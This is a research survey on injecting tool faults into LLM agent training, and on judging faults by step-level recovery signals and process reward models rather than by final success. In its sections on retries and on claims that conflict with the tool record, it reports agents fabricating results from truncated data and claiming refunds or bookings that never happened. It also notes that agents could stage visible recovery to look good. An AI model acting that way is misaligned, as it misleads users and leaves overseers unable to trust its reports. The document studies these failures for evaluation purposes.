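# Using step-level evidence of recovery, instead of final success, to judge how informative an injected fault is

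## Why final success is an expensive way to measure a fault

A tool-using agent is a language model that works on a task by calling software, for example to search a flight database, read the results, make a booking and update a calendar. An episode is one attempt at a task from start to finish, while a rollout is any sampled run of the agent, complete or cut short. Developers usually train these agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts each task several times, an automatic check marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and the training algorithm makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely.

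Most training environments contain tools that always work, but real tools are less reliable. *Agent-Reflex* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replayed agents on nine public benchmarks and logged all 177,700 tool returns, of which 24,510, about 14%, were errors. Some trainers therefore use fault injection. They place a controlled disturbance in the environment, such as a timeout or a wrong value, and let the agent learn to cope with it. The technique comes from dependable systems engineering, where it is used to study failures that are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to wait for in live use (*When Messages Go Wrong*, 2026).

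An agent may learn a great deal from one fault and nothing from another. The direct way to tell such faults apart is to run the agent to the end of the task many times under each fault and count the successes, but this is slow. A proposed alternative requires less computation: look only at the few steps after the fault and record whether the agent notices the error, retries sensibly and repairs the damage.

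### A booking task with a fault at call 5

Suppose an agent needs 60 tool calls to book a family holiday, and the trainer injects a fault at call 5, a flight search. A loud fault returns an explicit error, such as a message that the search has timed out. A silent fault returns a well-formed but wrong result, such as a normal list of flights in which one fare is 40% too low. Either way, the agent has 55 calls left, and the final check comes only after the last one. Sixty calls is realistic, since *TRIP-Bench* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes travel-planning dialogues that can involve more than 150.

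Agents respond quite differently to loud and silent faults. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) injected both kinds into multi-step tasks and tested six models. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong, so part of the 58.8% is false alarms.

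Faults also differ in persistence. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), which covers tools connected through a common interface, the Model Context Protocol, separates permanent, transient and intermittent faults and bases their frequencies on 57,240 issue and pull-request threads in public code repositories. Five kinds of fault, at ten points in the booking task, in four degrees of persistence or severity, make 200 candidate faults.

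To judge any of them, a trainer needs clean runs, which are runs of the same task with no fault. An agent can fail to book the holiday for reasons unrelated to call 5, so *SSCBench* (2026), a benchmark for fault-injection tests, injects a fault only after the agent has solved the clean version. But one clean run is an unreliable baseline. Kraishan found that two clean runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time.

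Faults are worth ranking because injecting them carelessly can do harm. *Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai et al., 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with disturbed tools and users and tested it on noisy delivery tasks. The model succeeded 21.50% of the time when training mixed clean and noisy runs and raised the difficulty gradually, 16.00% when training had no noise, and 13.25% when every run had noise. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun et al., 2026) made tools fail at random while training a travel planner. Failure rates up to 5% did little harm, but at 10% the agent did markedly worse even on a test without failures, because it completed too few training episodes to learn from. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) also raises the difficulty gradually, starting with mild noise and increasing it as the model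 copes.

This evidence is stronger on how much noise to inject than on which faults to choose. When Chen and colleagues kept the mixture of clean and noisy runs but dropped the gradual schedule, success fell only from 21.50% to 20.00%. The case for choosing individual faults relies more on a general argument about wasted rollouts. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *SENTINEL* for training tasks as a whole, saying that a task set fixed in advance fits the agent less well as the agent improves.

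### Damage, learnability and learning progress

A fault is informative if training on it should improve the current agent. Researchers have measured this in three ways, which can give conflicting results.

Damage is the success rate on clean runs minus the success rate under the fault. Chen and colleagues use it to adjust training. When the damage from a type of noise falls below 0.05, they treat the agent as adapted and make that noise harder and more frequent.

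Learnability is p(1-p), where p is the success rate under the fault. It peaks at 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time and falls to zero when the agent always succeeds or always fails.

*Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel, 2026) defines learning progress as performance on a task after some further training minus performance on it now. Of the three measures, this is the closest to what a trainer wants and the hardest to get, because nobody can observe it before the training is done. Estimates from past progress are noisy, describe an earlier version of the agent, and give no guidance on tasks where the agent has made no progress yet. Comparing whole training sequences requires retraining the agent for each one. Practice on one fault can also change performance on others. For example, an agent that learns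 to retry a flight search may also retry a hotel search.

Some invented figures for the booking task show how the measures come apart. Clean success is 0.60 throughout.

| Fault at call 5 | Success under fault | Damage | Learnability | Learning progress to expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight search times out once | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.25 | Some, if the agent retries badly now |
| Search tool disappears and no other tool can replace it | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 | None, the task is impossible |
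| Two fares look equally valid and one, at random, is wrong | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.21 | None, the agent can only guess |
| Search returns a harmless extra field | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.24 | Some on the task, none on faults |

In the last row, a fault that changes nothing still gets almost the highest possible learnability, because the booking task itself is of medium difficulty for this agent. The guessing row matches a limitation that *LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) states for its own method, using the example of a coin flip. The results vary, so the score is high, but there is nothing to learn.

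### Why trainers use p(1-p)

Learnability, p(1-p), is the variance of a yes-or-no result, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. The average result is p. Squaring a 0 or a 1 doesn't change it, so the average squared result is also p. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average, which is p - p², or p(1-p).

Variance matters because of how common training algorithms assign credit. In group-normalised training, of which GRPO is the best-known example, the agent runs the same task several times and each run gets a score relative to its group:

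advantage = (result of this run - group average) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes the actions in that run more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. If all eight runs of the booking task fail, every result equals the group average, so every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from 480 tool calls. It also learns nothing if all eight succeed. *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses the average size of the advantage as a stand-in for learning gain. For yes-or-no results, this average is 2√(p(1-p)), which again peaks when the success rate p is one half.

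Foster and colleagues also relate learnability to improvement. For a small training step, the expected improvement is roughly proportional to the squared length of the gradient, the direction in which training moves the model's parameters. Under some simplifying assumptions, that squared length is at most p(1-p) times a factor that depends on the model. This is only an upper bound, so high learnability allows improvement but doesn't guarantee it. One heavily trained model in their experiments barely improved even though many high-learnability questions remained.

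GRPO complicates the argument because it divides by the standard deviation, which removes p(1-p) from the ceiling. *Goldilocks RL* (Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe, 2026) derives the GRPO gradient directly and finds that a factor of √(p(1-p)) remains, multiplied by the difference between the average gradients of successful and failed runs. The two analyses make different assumptions, but in both, a group with no variation produces no update. There is also experimental support, though from mathematics rather than broken tools. When Foster and colleagues trained on high-learnability questions, they matched the best test accuracy of ordinary training in 1.5 to 3.3 times fewer steps.

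How faulted runs affect training depends largely on which runs share a group. Chen and colleagues normalise clean and noisy runs separately, so if every faulted run fails, those runs contribute nothing. Dong and colleagues put both kinds in one group, so faulted runs that all fail can still get negative advantages because the clean runs succeeded. Those advantages change the parameters, but they don't distinguish a good response to the fault from a bad one.

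### What it costs to estimate a success rate

All of these measures depend on a success rate p, which has a standard error of √(p(1-p)/n) when estimated from n episodes. A 95% margin is about 1.96 standard errors, so a margin of ±0.10 at p = 0.5 requires 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.10², or about 96 episodes per fault. Testing 200 faults would take about 19,200 episodes, or 1.15 million tool calls at 60 calls per episode. Halving the margin would quadruple both numbers.

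Measuring damage takes more episodes, because it compares two rates. To tell 60% success from 50% with the usual standards (a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), a trainer needs about 385 episodes per condition. One set of clean runs can serve all 200 faults, but the faulted runs alone come to 77,000 episodes. Chen and colleagues use a threshold of 0.05, which is an even smaller difference. They run each task 64 times, with at most half the runs noisy. When success rates are near one half, the gap measured on a single task has a standard error of about 0.125. The threshold is therefore usable only for an average over many tasks, which is more practical for a few noise types than for 200 separate faults.

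*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 agent rollouts that cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. At that rate, the 19,200 episodes needed to rank the 200 faults once would cost about $35,000, though a 60-call booking could easily cost more than the paper's average task. By comparison, *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of evaluating one agent on eight benchmarks at roughly $800. Wu and colleagues used about 40,000 episodes for training (1,000 queries, eight runs per query and five passes), so ranking the faults once would take nearly half as many episodes as training. The ranking also starts to go out of date as soon as the agent learns something.

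Long runs also take time. The training setup of *VSearcher* (2026), a search agent limited to 30 tool calls, allows a run up to two and a half hours before it times out. *WAR* (2026) reports that when every run in a batch must finish before the next training stage begins, a few very long ones leave expensive processors idle. Generating runs is not always the slowest step, however. In a multi-turn tool-calling profile from *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026), updating the model took longer. The update time also grew rapidly with the number of runs, so in a setup like that, training on fewer runs would shorten both steps, whereas generating the same number of runs faster would shorten only the generation step. Measuring faults separately from training involves no updates, so generating the runs takes nearly all the time.

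A trainer doesn't need 96 episodes per fault to find faults of middling difficulty. Learnability, p(1-p), changes little near its peak, so mistaking a success rate of 0.5 for 0.6 gives 0.24 instead of 0.25. Foster and colleagues use eight attempts per question. Small samples fail when p is close to 0 or 1. According to Mahrooghi and colleagues, all G runs in a group get the same score with probability p^G + (1-p)^G. With eight runs, that is under 1% at p = 0.5, but at p = 0.05 every run fails in about 66% of groups, which makes a fault the agent can occasionally overcome look the same as an impossible one. Trainers can discard such groups to avoid a useless update, but, as Mahrooghi and colleagues point out, only after completing the runs.

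The final result also mixes the effect of the fault with everything else that happens in the episode. Kraishan compared the end states of faulted and clean runs across 1,694 usable trials. Only a missing tool clearly lowered agreement, from the clean baseline of 63.3% to 39.9%. The effects of timeouts, renamed parameters and silent corruption stayed within ordinary run-to-run variation, even though the same trials had shown a large difference in how often agents noticed the problem.

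### Using the steps after the fault instead

In the booking task, a trainer could stop the run at call 10 and record whether the agent mentioned the timeout in calls 6 to 10, whether it repeated the same search, changed the dates or switched tools, and whether it avoided booking the same seat twice. This shorter run uses 10 calls instead of the full episode's 60, and it yields several observations instead of one success or failure. These observations are a surrogate, an early measurement used in place of the result the trainer cares about.

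Whether this cuts the number of rollouts depends on how well calls 6 to 10 predict the rest, and on how many full episodes the trainer must still run to check. *PALADIN* (Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues, 2025) trained agents on more than 50,000 runs with annotated recoveries and measured recovery separately from task success. The two rates had an encouraging correlation of 0.91. But one automated grader assigned both scores, and the correlation shows that agents that recover more also succeed more, not that early recovery can rank faults. An agent that recovers perfectly from a timeout has nothing left to learn from it, and older step-based scores for choosing training tasks missed learnability.

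Step-level evidence of recovery can also be gamed. An agent can announce an error and retry just to appear to recover. A fault generator, the program or model that proposes faults, can favour faults that cause a lot of visible recovery but little learning.

How serious this is depends on how the trainer uses the evidence. The trainer can use the recovery record to score faults and choose which ones the agent meets next, while still rewarding the agent for final success. SENTINEL, by Wang and colleagues, comes close to this. It looks for recurring mistakes in failed runs and writes new tasks around them, and its main reward remains a yes-or-no check of the finished task. Step-level measures can also score runs without being used as rewards. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) compares the probabilities that a model assigns to its actions before and after training and uses the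 ratio to predict whether a run will succeed.

The other use is to reward the agent. *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026) uses step-by-step estimates of progress as a training reward, but acknowledges that progress in such tasks has no objective ground truth for checking them. Dong and colleagues supplement the final result with supervision for individual tokens (the word fragments a model produces).

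When the evidence is used only to score faults, the agent gains nothing directly from appearing to recover, and most of the pressure to inflate the score falls on the fault generator. If the evidence is used to reward the agent, an agent that retries the flight search at call 6 is rewarded for retrying even if the family's holiday is never booked.

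## Recording whether an agent noticed, retried sensibly and repaired the damage

A recovery signal is a measurement taken at one or more steps after a fault. In the booking task, a trainer can record whether the agent reports a problem with the flight search, whether its next action differs from the failed one, whether it keeps calling the same tool, and whether it leaves the bookings in the right state. The trainer needs to record each of these separately, because an agent can report a timeout and then do nothing useful, or work around the timeout without reporting it.

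Kraishan measured all four in the same trials. The tasks came from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark that simulates services such as travel booking, share trading and messaging. These services run as ordinary program objects, so a script can inject a fault at a chosen call and read the service's state afterwards. Kraishan fixed a set of 24 multi-step tasks in advance. Six models attempted each task twice under five conditions, for 1,440 trials: a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter, a silently corrupted value and no fault. Two of the models ran another 480 trials with an added instruction to check every result, for a total of 1,920.

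### Firing one fault and confirming that it fired

Kraishan allowed one fault per trial, so no other injected fault could explain what the agent did next. The fault fired on the first eligible call at or after step T/2 (rounded down), where T is the number of user turns in the task. For the silent fault, the script ran the real call and then altered only the result, so the service's own state stayed correct. For example, it changed a number by 20% to 60% or dropped an item from a list.

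A planned fault doesn't always fire. Timeouts fired in 99% of the trials that planned them and corrupted values in 97%, but renamed parameters fired in only 74% and missing tools in 71%, because those two fire only when the agent calls a particular tool. Kraishan left out the trials in which nothing fired. At a 71% firing rate, a trainer needs about 141 runs to get 100 usable ones, and those 100 are a selected sample, since the agent happened to choose the affected tool in all of them. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of this by attaching the fault to a group of interchangeable tools. Whichever one the agent calls first fails, and the others keep working.

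A fault can also fire and change nothing. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, ran four agents on 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server. One of their faults cuts a tool's result short, but in 84 of the 307 runs where it fired, there was nothing to cut, for instance because the result had only one row. The log should therefore include both the result the tool would have returned and the result the agent received. If they match, the run is equivalent to a clean run.

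Replaying a recording is the tidiest way to get both. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) runs the agent once with working tools and stores every response. It then runs the agent again from the stored responses, changes exactly one, and marks the first step at which the two runs differ. Once the agent makes a call that isn't in the recording, the real tools take over.

### Noticing

Kraishan counts an agent as noticing a fault if its text treats the tool's result as a problem. A separate language model, the judge, decides whether it does from one tool call, its result and the agent's next message. The judge is not told whether the trial contained a fault.

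To test the judge, Kraishan labelled a sample of trials by hand. A version with three labels (no reaction, acknowledgement, and noticing something odd but explaining it away) worked poorly, with a kappa of 0.47. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. With a yes-or-no label, the judge matched the hand labels on 85.9% of 92 trials, a kappa of 0.69. Two human annotators also disagreed at times on a similar yes-or-no question in *AgentCheck*, where their kappa with each other was 0.75 and the judge's kappas with them were 0.78 and 0.72.

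| Condition | Trials | Agent reported a problem | Points above the no-fault rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 306 | 26.8% | – |
| Silently corrupted value | 374 | 58.8% | 32.0 |
| Timeout | 379 | 91.6% | 64.8 |
| Missing tool | 273 | 91.2% | 64.4 |
| Renamed parameter | 284 | 91.2% | 64.4 |
| All explicit errors | 936 | 91.3% | 64.5 |

Agents reported the three loud faults equally often, even though these faults call for quite different responses. All three differ from the corrupted value in producing an error message. Timing doesn't explain the difference in reporting, since timeouts and corrupted values both fired at a median of step 2.

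The no-fault row changes how to read the others. Suppose an agent raises false alarms at rate f whatever the tool returns, and really notices the fault at rate d. The observed rate is then d + (1-d)f, which gives

d = (observed rate - f) / (1 - f)

With f = 0.268, agents noticed an estimated 88% of the loud faults and 44% of the silent ones after correction. The correction relies on a rough assumption, but a trainer who used the uncorrected 58.8% would conclude that agents noticed most silent faults, when they probably missed more than half.

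Kraishan's 26.8% baseline covers only clean trials in which the call under study succeeded. The services also produce their own errors, such as failed logins, and agents correctly reported 90% of these. Counting those reports as false alarms would have inflated the baseline. The judge also read clean trials at their midpoint, whereas 42.1% of the faults fired at step 1 or 2. A replayed recording allows a closer match, because the trainer can ask the judge about the same call with and without the fault.

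An agent that notices a problem but doesn't mention it is recorded as not having noticed. Such cases may be uncommon. In the extra 480 trials, agents were instructed to check briefly, after every call, whether the result was what they expected. If they had been noticing problems silently, this instruction should have led them to mention more of them, but the reporting rate for corrupted values went from 60.6% to 59.6%. This is weak evidence because it comes from one instruction and two models of the same family.

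### Whether the agent had anything to notice

Suppose the flight search returns a fare that is 40% too low and the agent books it without comment. The agent may have overlooked the true fare on the next page, or it may never have opened that page. Both cases count as a failure to notice, but in the first the agent needs to read more carefully, and in the second it needs to check more often.

*SSCBench* separates these cases by recording the step at which valid counterevidence reaches the agent and the step at which the agent first uses the affected fact, in a message or in the arguments of a call. A call made only to look the fact up doesn't count as use. Counterevidence is valid if it comes from a source at least as authoritative as the faulty result, concerns the same item in the same state, is unaffected by the fault, and is enough to contradict the wrong value given what the agent already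 knows. It can arrive before first use, after it, or never.

The benchmark ran 1,191 faulted episodes in simulated retail and airline customer service. In its most revealing fault, the agent asks to change a reservation and the tool reports success, but the reservation stays as it was. Reading the reservation again would expose the error. In the main analysis, 101 of 141 runs relied on the false report. The agent saw evidence against the report before first using it in 17 of those 101 runs, only afterwards in 27, and never in 57. So only 17 runs show an agent disregarding evidence it had in time.

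Models differed sharply in whether they checked the reservation before relying on the report. GPT-5.6 Luna saw that it was unchanged in all 29 of its runs, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in none of 30. When the experimenters removed a cue in the interface's wording to read the reservation back, the number of runs in which the agent saw counterevidence in time fell from 54 of 115 to none, and the number in which it relied on the false report rose from 76 to all 115.

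Agents can miss a problem even when the evidence arrives in time. Another fault moved a trip's return date to before the outbound flight. The same tool result contained the outbound date, so every agent could see the contradiction from the start, but agents relied on the wrong date in all 149 runs.

*SSCBench* also includes a fault only if the agent can discover the truth through some permitted sequence of calls before it has to use the value. This rule is worth copying because it excludes faults like the two equally plausible fares, where the agent can only guess.

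Finding these moments automatically is harder than detecting that something went wrong. An automated diagnosis tool, given a description of the fault, identified reliance on it fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.82 (a measure combining precision and recall). But it found the exact step of first reliance in only 51% of the runs where human reviewers had located one. It detected only 9% of the cases in which no counterevidence arrived, compared with at least 90% of the others. The benchmark's own method, which applies rules written for each fault, matched the reviewers' exact step in 75 of 79 cases. If a signal covers only calls 6 to 10, an error of a few steps can place the event outside that window, so fault-specific rules are worth writing.

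### Changing course and repeating a call

Kraishan counts an agent as replanning if its first action after the fault differs from the failed action in tool or arguments. Repetition means three or more consecutive calls to the same tool after the fault, even if the arguments change. Kraishan reports exact repeats separately. A program can compute all of these measures from the call log, without a judge.

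Models that replan more often can notice problems less often. Kraishan paired three reasoning models, which deliberate at length before acting, with ordinary models from the same families. The reasoning models reported problems 9.3 points less often and changed their next action 10.4 points more often. A score that added the two signals would have hidden both differences.

The definition of replanning suits loud faults better than silent ones. If a search times out and the agent repeats it, which is often the right response, that doesn't count as replanning. If the search returns a wrong fare and the agent accepts it and moves on to hotels, that does count, because the next action differs from the last, even though the agent hasn't noticed the error. A better test for silent faults is whether the next action differs from what the agent does at the same point in clean runs. This comparison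 needs more than one clean run, because an agent that samples its actions at random will sometimes act differently even without a fault.

Repetition has the same weakness. Between 12.5% and 22.2% of trials met this definition, depending on the fault, and corrupted values produced the highest rate. But exact repeats occurred in only 0.8% to 1.8% of trials, so most of these runs of calls involved new arguments. An agent comparing fares for three dates would produce the same pattern without a fault. Kraishan doesn't define repetition for clean trials, so we can't tell how much of the 22.2% the fault caused. That comparison matters because clean trials can have similar rates to faulty ones. For example, 25.9% of trials with a corrupted value hit the limit of 15 tool calls, but so did 23.2% of clean trials.

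Exact repetition doesn't prove that the agent missed the error, either. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) tested six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Having a failed call in the context raised the probability of repeating it from 0.06 to 0.54. Gumaan then varied the result attached to the same call (failure, success or a neutral acknowledgement) and traced 83% of the effect to the presence of the call's text. These models tend to copy recent text from their context, whatever the error message means. The low rate of exact repeats in Kraishan's trials suggests that larger models do this much less.

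### Sensible retrying depends on what still works

Whether a retry is sensible depends on the environment as well as the agent. If chance decides whether a fault clears on the next call, an agent that retries everything can look robust, and one that made a reasonable attempt can look bad. *BENCH2ROBUST* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) removes this luck by fixing in advance what remains solvable. In its first scenario, the original tool still works and a retry can succeed. In the second, one tool stays blocked for the whole episode and the agent must switch to an equivalent. In the third, every route is blocked, and the agent should stop and pass the problem to a person.

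For the flight search, the same three actions then mean different things:

| What still works | Search again | Use another search tool | Stop and tell the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original search | Repairs the fault | Unnecessary | Gives up too early |
| Only another search tool | Wasted after a try or two | Repairs the fault | Gives up too early |
| Nothing | Wasted after a try or two | Wasted once that tool has failed too | Correct |

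Judging by final success gives no credit for the bottom-right cell, because the usual task checks mark every run of an impossible task as a failure. For that reason, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues leave that scenario out of their main evaluation. A record of the steps can distinguish an agent that stopped for a good reason from one that kept searching until it ran out of calls.

The agent doesn't know which scenario it is in, so one retry after a timeout is reasonable in all three. The reasonable number of retries depends on the odds that another one will work. In the tests by Kaynar and colleagues, a retry after a temporary fault works half the time. Suppose half of all timeouts come from permanent faults. After k failed retries, the probability that the fault is permanent is 1/(1 + 0.5^k), or 67% after one and 80% after two. The first retry then works 25% of the time, the second 17% and the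 third 10%. A rule such as "at most two identical retries, then switch or report" follows from these odds, and the trainer can adjust it to the mix of faults. A refused permission is different, because the agent can see from the message that repeating the call won't help.

Counting retries as recovery can therefore reward runs that are less likely to succeed. For faults that never clear, Kaynar and colleagues grouped runs by how often the agent repeated the same visibly failing call. Runs with three or more repeats reached the right answer 10.9% of the time, compared with 45.1% for runs with at most one. Part of this gap arises because the hardest faults, such as refused permissions, also lead to more retries.

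Chen, Nguyen and colleagues also measured how much tool faults reduced success overall. They ran seven models on ten sets of tasks, with a 40% chance of a fault on most calls and at most five such random faults per episode. Success fell in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task set, by up to 46.7 points. The exception was a rise of six points on a set of only 50 tasks, which is within the noise. The conditions were deliberately harsh. The totals don't show which response went wrong, but they do show that success with working tools is a poor guide to success with broken ones.

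A retry can also do harm, because a real service can complete an action and then lose the reply. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues assume that a call which returns an error never ran, so repeating it is safe. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, interrupted or repeated calls that changed a database. Each of three simple set-ups applied the action more than once in 117 of 200 cases. A fuller set-up did so in none. It gave each action a fixed identifier, so that the database could recognise a repeated request, and kept its own record of each action.

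Xu replayed stored model outputs, so the figures measure the software around the agent, not the agent's judgement. They still help show what counts as a sensible retry. Repeating a flight search is harmless, but after a payment times out, a sensible agent checks whether it went through before trying again.

### Repairing the state

Kraishan measures repair by comparing the final state of a faulted run with that of a clean run by the same model on the same task:

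A = (reference fields with the same value in both runs) / (all reference fields)

The agent counts as having recovered only if A = 1. The reference is the model's own clean run instead of a correct answer, so a model that can't do the task at all isn't counted as failing to recover. A drawback is that every field counts equally. If the booking task has 20 fields and the runs differ only in the wording of a calendar note, A is 0.95 and the run fails, just as it would if the agent had booked the same seat twice.

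Two clean runs of the same model therefore often fail this test when compared with each other. Their agreement averaged 63.3%, ranging from 84.4% for the ordinary version of Claude Haiku 4.5 to 41.7% for three of the other models. After a timeout, the average was 59.6%, only 3.7 points below that baseline. Without the baseline, this would look like a failure to recover in about 40% of trials.

The measure also misses wrong values that the agent reads but never writes. After a silent corruption, 60.4% of trials ended in the same state as the clean run, although agents had let the wrong value pass in 41% of them. For example, an agent that quotes the wrong fare to the family but books the right flight still leaves the correct final state. *SSCBench* separates avoiding the error, later dropping the false belief, and undoing its effects. In its reservation fault, 27 runs included late counterevidence,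 and in 26 of them the agent no longer endorsed the false report by the end. This shows that those agents dropped the false belief, but only checking the reservation can show whether they also undid its effects.

A run that stops at call 10 has no final state to compare. A trainer can read the few fields that the fault put at risk, such as the number of seats held, the fare stored and the amount charged, and compare them with clean runs at the same point. Checking only these fields also removes most of the irrelevant differences. Kraishan compared only final states, so it is still unknown how well such a narrow check works. The state must come from the service, not from the agent's log. When Xu disabled the database check that follows a crash, the action had taken effect in all 100 relevant cases, but this could not be determined from the software's own record.

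Recovery rates also depend on the denominator. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Suresh Babu and Agrawal, 2026) divides successful recoveries by the number of failures the system detected. Zhu and colleagues divide by the number of runs in which the agent encountered the fault. If an agent encounters a wrong fare in 100 runs, notices it in 40 and repairs it in 36 of those, the recovery rate is 90% by the first method and 36% by the second. If some of the candidate faults are silent, only the second method allows a fair comparison.

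### Claims that conflict with the tool record

An agent's own account of its recovery is the least reliable evidence. Kaynar and colleagues compared final answers with known correct ones in 2,100 faulted runs, and in 17.3% of the runs the agent stated a wrong or unsupported result as fact. The rate ranged from 5.5% to 25.9% across the four agents, and it reached 38.3% when the fault cut a result short. In one example, an agent received half the rows and reported total revenue of $32,000 "across all rows", when the true total was $48,750.

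The authors attribute many of these cases to agents accepting damaged data when they first received it. When the fault returned partial or garbled data, the agent repeated the affected call at most once in 91% of runs. To test whether the content was responsible, they kept the fault at the same point and varied only what the tool returned. Partial data led to fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs and explicit refusals in 16.0%.

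Agents make similar claims without injected faults. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied failed runs from a customer-service benchmark. In 45% of the airline failures and 47% of the retail failures, the agent's last message claimed an action that had not happened, such as a refund. Language-model judges were poor at telling these runs from real successes. Their best AUROC was 0.65, meaning they ranked a false success as more suspicious than a real one 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They tended to believe confident wording. A simple classifier trained on word frequencies reached 0.83, so the text contains some evidence of false success, but the classifier needed training examples labelled from the environment's state.

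Many false claims are easy to check because the evidence is already in the run. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes overclaiming from ordinary hallucination on this basis, since the tool records in the agent's context show whether an overclaim is true. Kaynar and colleagues wrote a program that extracts the main values from an answer and flags the answer if none of them appears in any tool result. It also recalculates simple totals and averages. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.4% with these checks and a second model that supervised the agent after each error.

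The checks fail on truncated data, where fabrication rose from 38.3% to 40.7%. The $32,000 total is a correct sum of the rows the agent received, so it agrees with the tool record. Unlike someone monitoring a live agent, the trainer injected the fault and has the undamaged result, so a program can test whether the agent's figure matches the damaged version or the real one.

### Which signals to take from state and which from text

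The trainer should use the state of the environment to determine whether the agent repaired the damage, and the call log to determine whether it replanned or repeated itself. Only noticing needs to be judged from the agent's text. Judges are much more dependable when they have a fact to check against. When Kaynar and colleagues had two judges sort 216 runs into types of behaviour, such as retry loops and drifting off the task, the judges agreed on 67% (a kappa of 0.58). When the same judges compared the final answers in those runs with the known truth, they agreed on 94% (a kappa of 0.91).

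For the booking task with a fault at call 5, the record of calls 6 to 10 could look like this:

| Signal | What to record | Source | No-fault comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Whether a message reports a problem with the search result | Text, read by a judge | Reports about the same call in clean runs |
| Chance to notice | When the true fare appears, and when the agent first uses the wrong one | Tool results, call arguments and messages | How often clean runs look up the fare again |
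| Change of course | Whether the next call differs from the usual one | Call log | The next call in several clean runs |
| Repetition | Exact repeats, and the number allowed by what still works | Call log | Consecutive calls to the same tool in clean runs |
| Repair | Seats held, fare stored and amount charged | The booking service | The same fields after call 10 in clean runs |

If the agent says it fixed the booking but the service shows two seats instead of one, the run counts as unrepaired. The record should still include the agent's message, because a false claim of repair is a separate failure.

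The agent's text is still needed as evidence, because when an agent reads a wrong fare and never writes it anywhere, the booking service has no record of the fault, and the agent's messages may be the only evidence of whether it noticed. The rate at which agents report silent faults is also the closest to their false-alarm rate, so these faults need the most clean runs for comparison.

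## Scoring the steps after a fault with process reward models

A process reward model scores each step of a run, whereas an outcome reward model scores the run as a whole. If a flight search times out at call 5 of a booking task, a process reward model can score calls 6 to 10 before the task ends, without a separate rule for each fault. Developers mostly use process reward models to choose between candidate actions or to reward agents in training.

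Depending on the process reward model, a high score can mean that the step was correct or that success is now more likely. These two can differ after a fault.

| Scorer | Where its labels come from | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Human-labelled model | People mark each step | The step was correct |
| Sampled continuations | The agent finishes the task many times from that step | Success is likely from here |
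| Promise and progress | Results of complete runs, passed back step by step | Success is likely, or likelier than before |
| Implicit reward | Pairs of better and worse runs | The action is typical of better runs |
| Hindsight credit | The known result of the same run | The action fits the success that followed |
| Untrained judge | None | The step appears to make progress |

### Human labels and sampled continuations

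The most direct method is to have people mark each step and train a model to predict their marks:

score(t) = probability that a person would mark step t as correct, given the task and the steps so far

Process reward models began in mathematics, where a step is usually either right or wrong. Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) point out in *AgentPRM* that agent tasks are less clear-cut. An agent that clicks the wrong button can often press "back" and lose nothing. If it has to log in before posting a comment, it must first leave the page where the comment goes.

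The alternative is to measure what happens next. The trainer restores the environment to its state after step t, lets the agent finish the task N times, and counts the successes:

Q(t) = successful continuations / N

The proportion of continuations that succeed from a step estimates how likely the current agent is to succeed from that point. A common variant sets Q(t) to 1 if any continuation succeeds and to 0 otherwise, so it measures only whether success is still possible. With 16 continuations per step, the number Xi and colleagues used for comparison, a step from which the agent succeeds 20% of the time gets a 1 in 97% of cases. A timeout that lowers the success rate from 60% to 50% would almost never change this label, so a trainer scoring faults should use the proportion instead.

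### Promise and progress

Xi and colleagues train one model to predict two quantities. Promise is Q(t), the expected final result after the agent takes its action at step t. Progress is the improvement due to that action:

progress(t) = Q(t) - V(t)

Here V(t) is the expected result just before the action, averaged over the actions the agent might take. In their tasks, the reward comes only at the end and each action has a fixed effect on the environment. They can therefore replace V(t) with the promise of the previous step, which gives

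progress(t) = Q(t) - Q(t-1)

The labels come from complete runs, without extra continuations from every step. The target for the last step is the actual result. The target for each earlier step combines the model's predictions for the steps that follow, a technique called temporal-difference learning. The training loss penalises errors in both promise and progress.

In a test on WebShop, a simulated online shop, the model guided an agent's search over possible actions. With the widest search, a 3-billion-parameter agent succeeded on 76.0% of tasks, compared with 57.0% using an outcome reward model and 54.5% using a model that scored only the promise of each step. Removing the progress term also lowered performance. But these tasks allowed at most six turns and had no injected faults.

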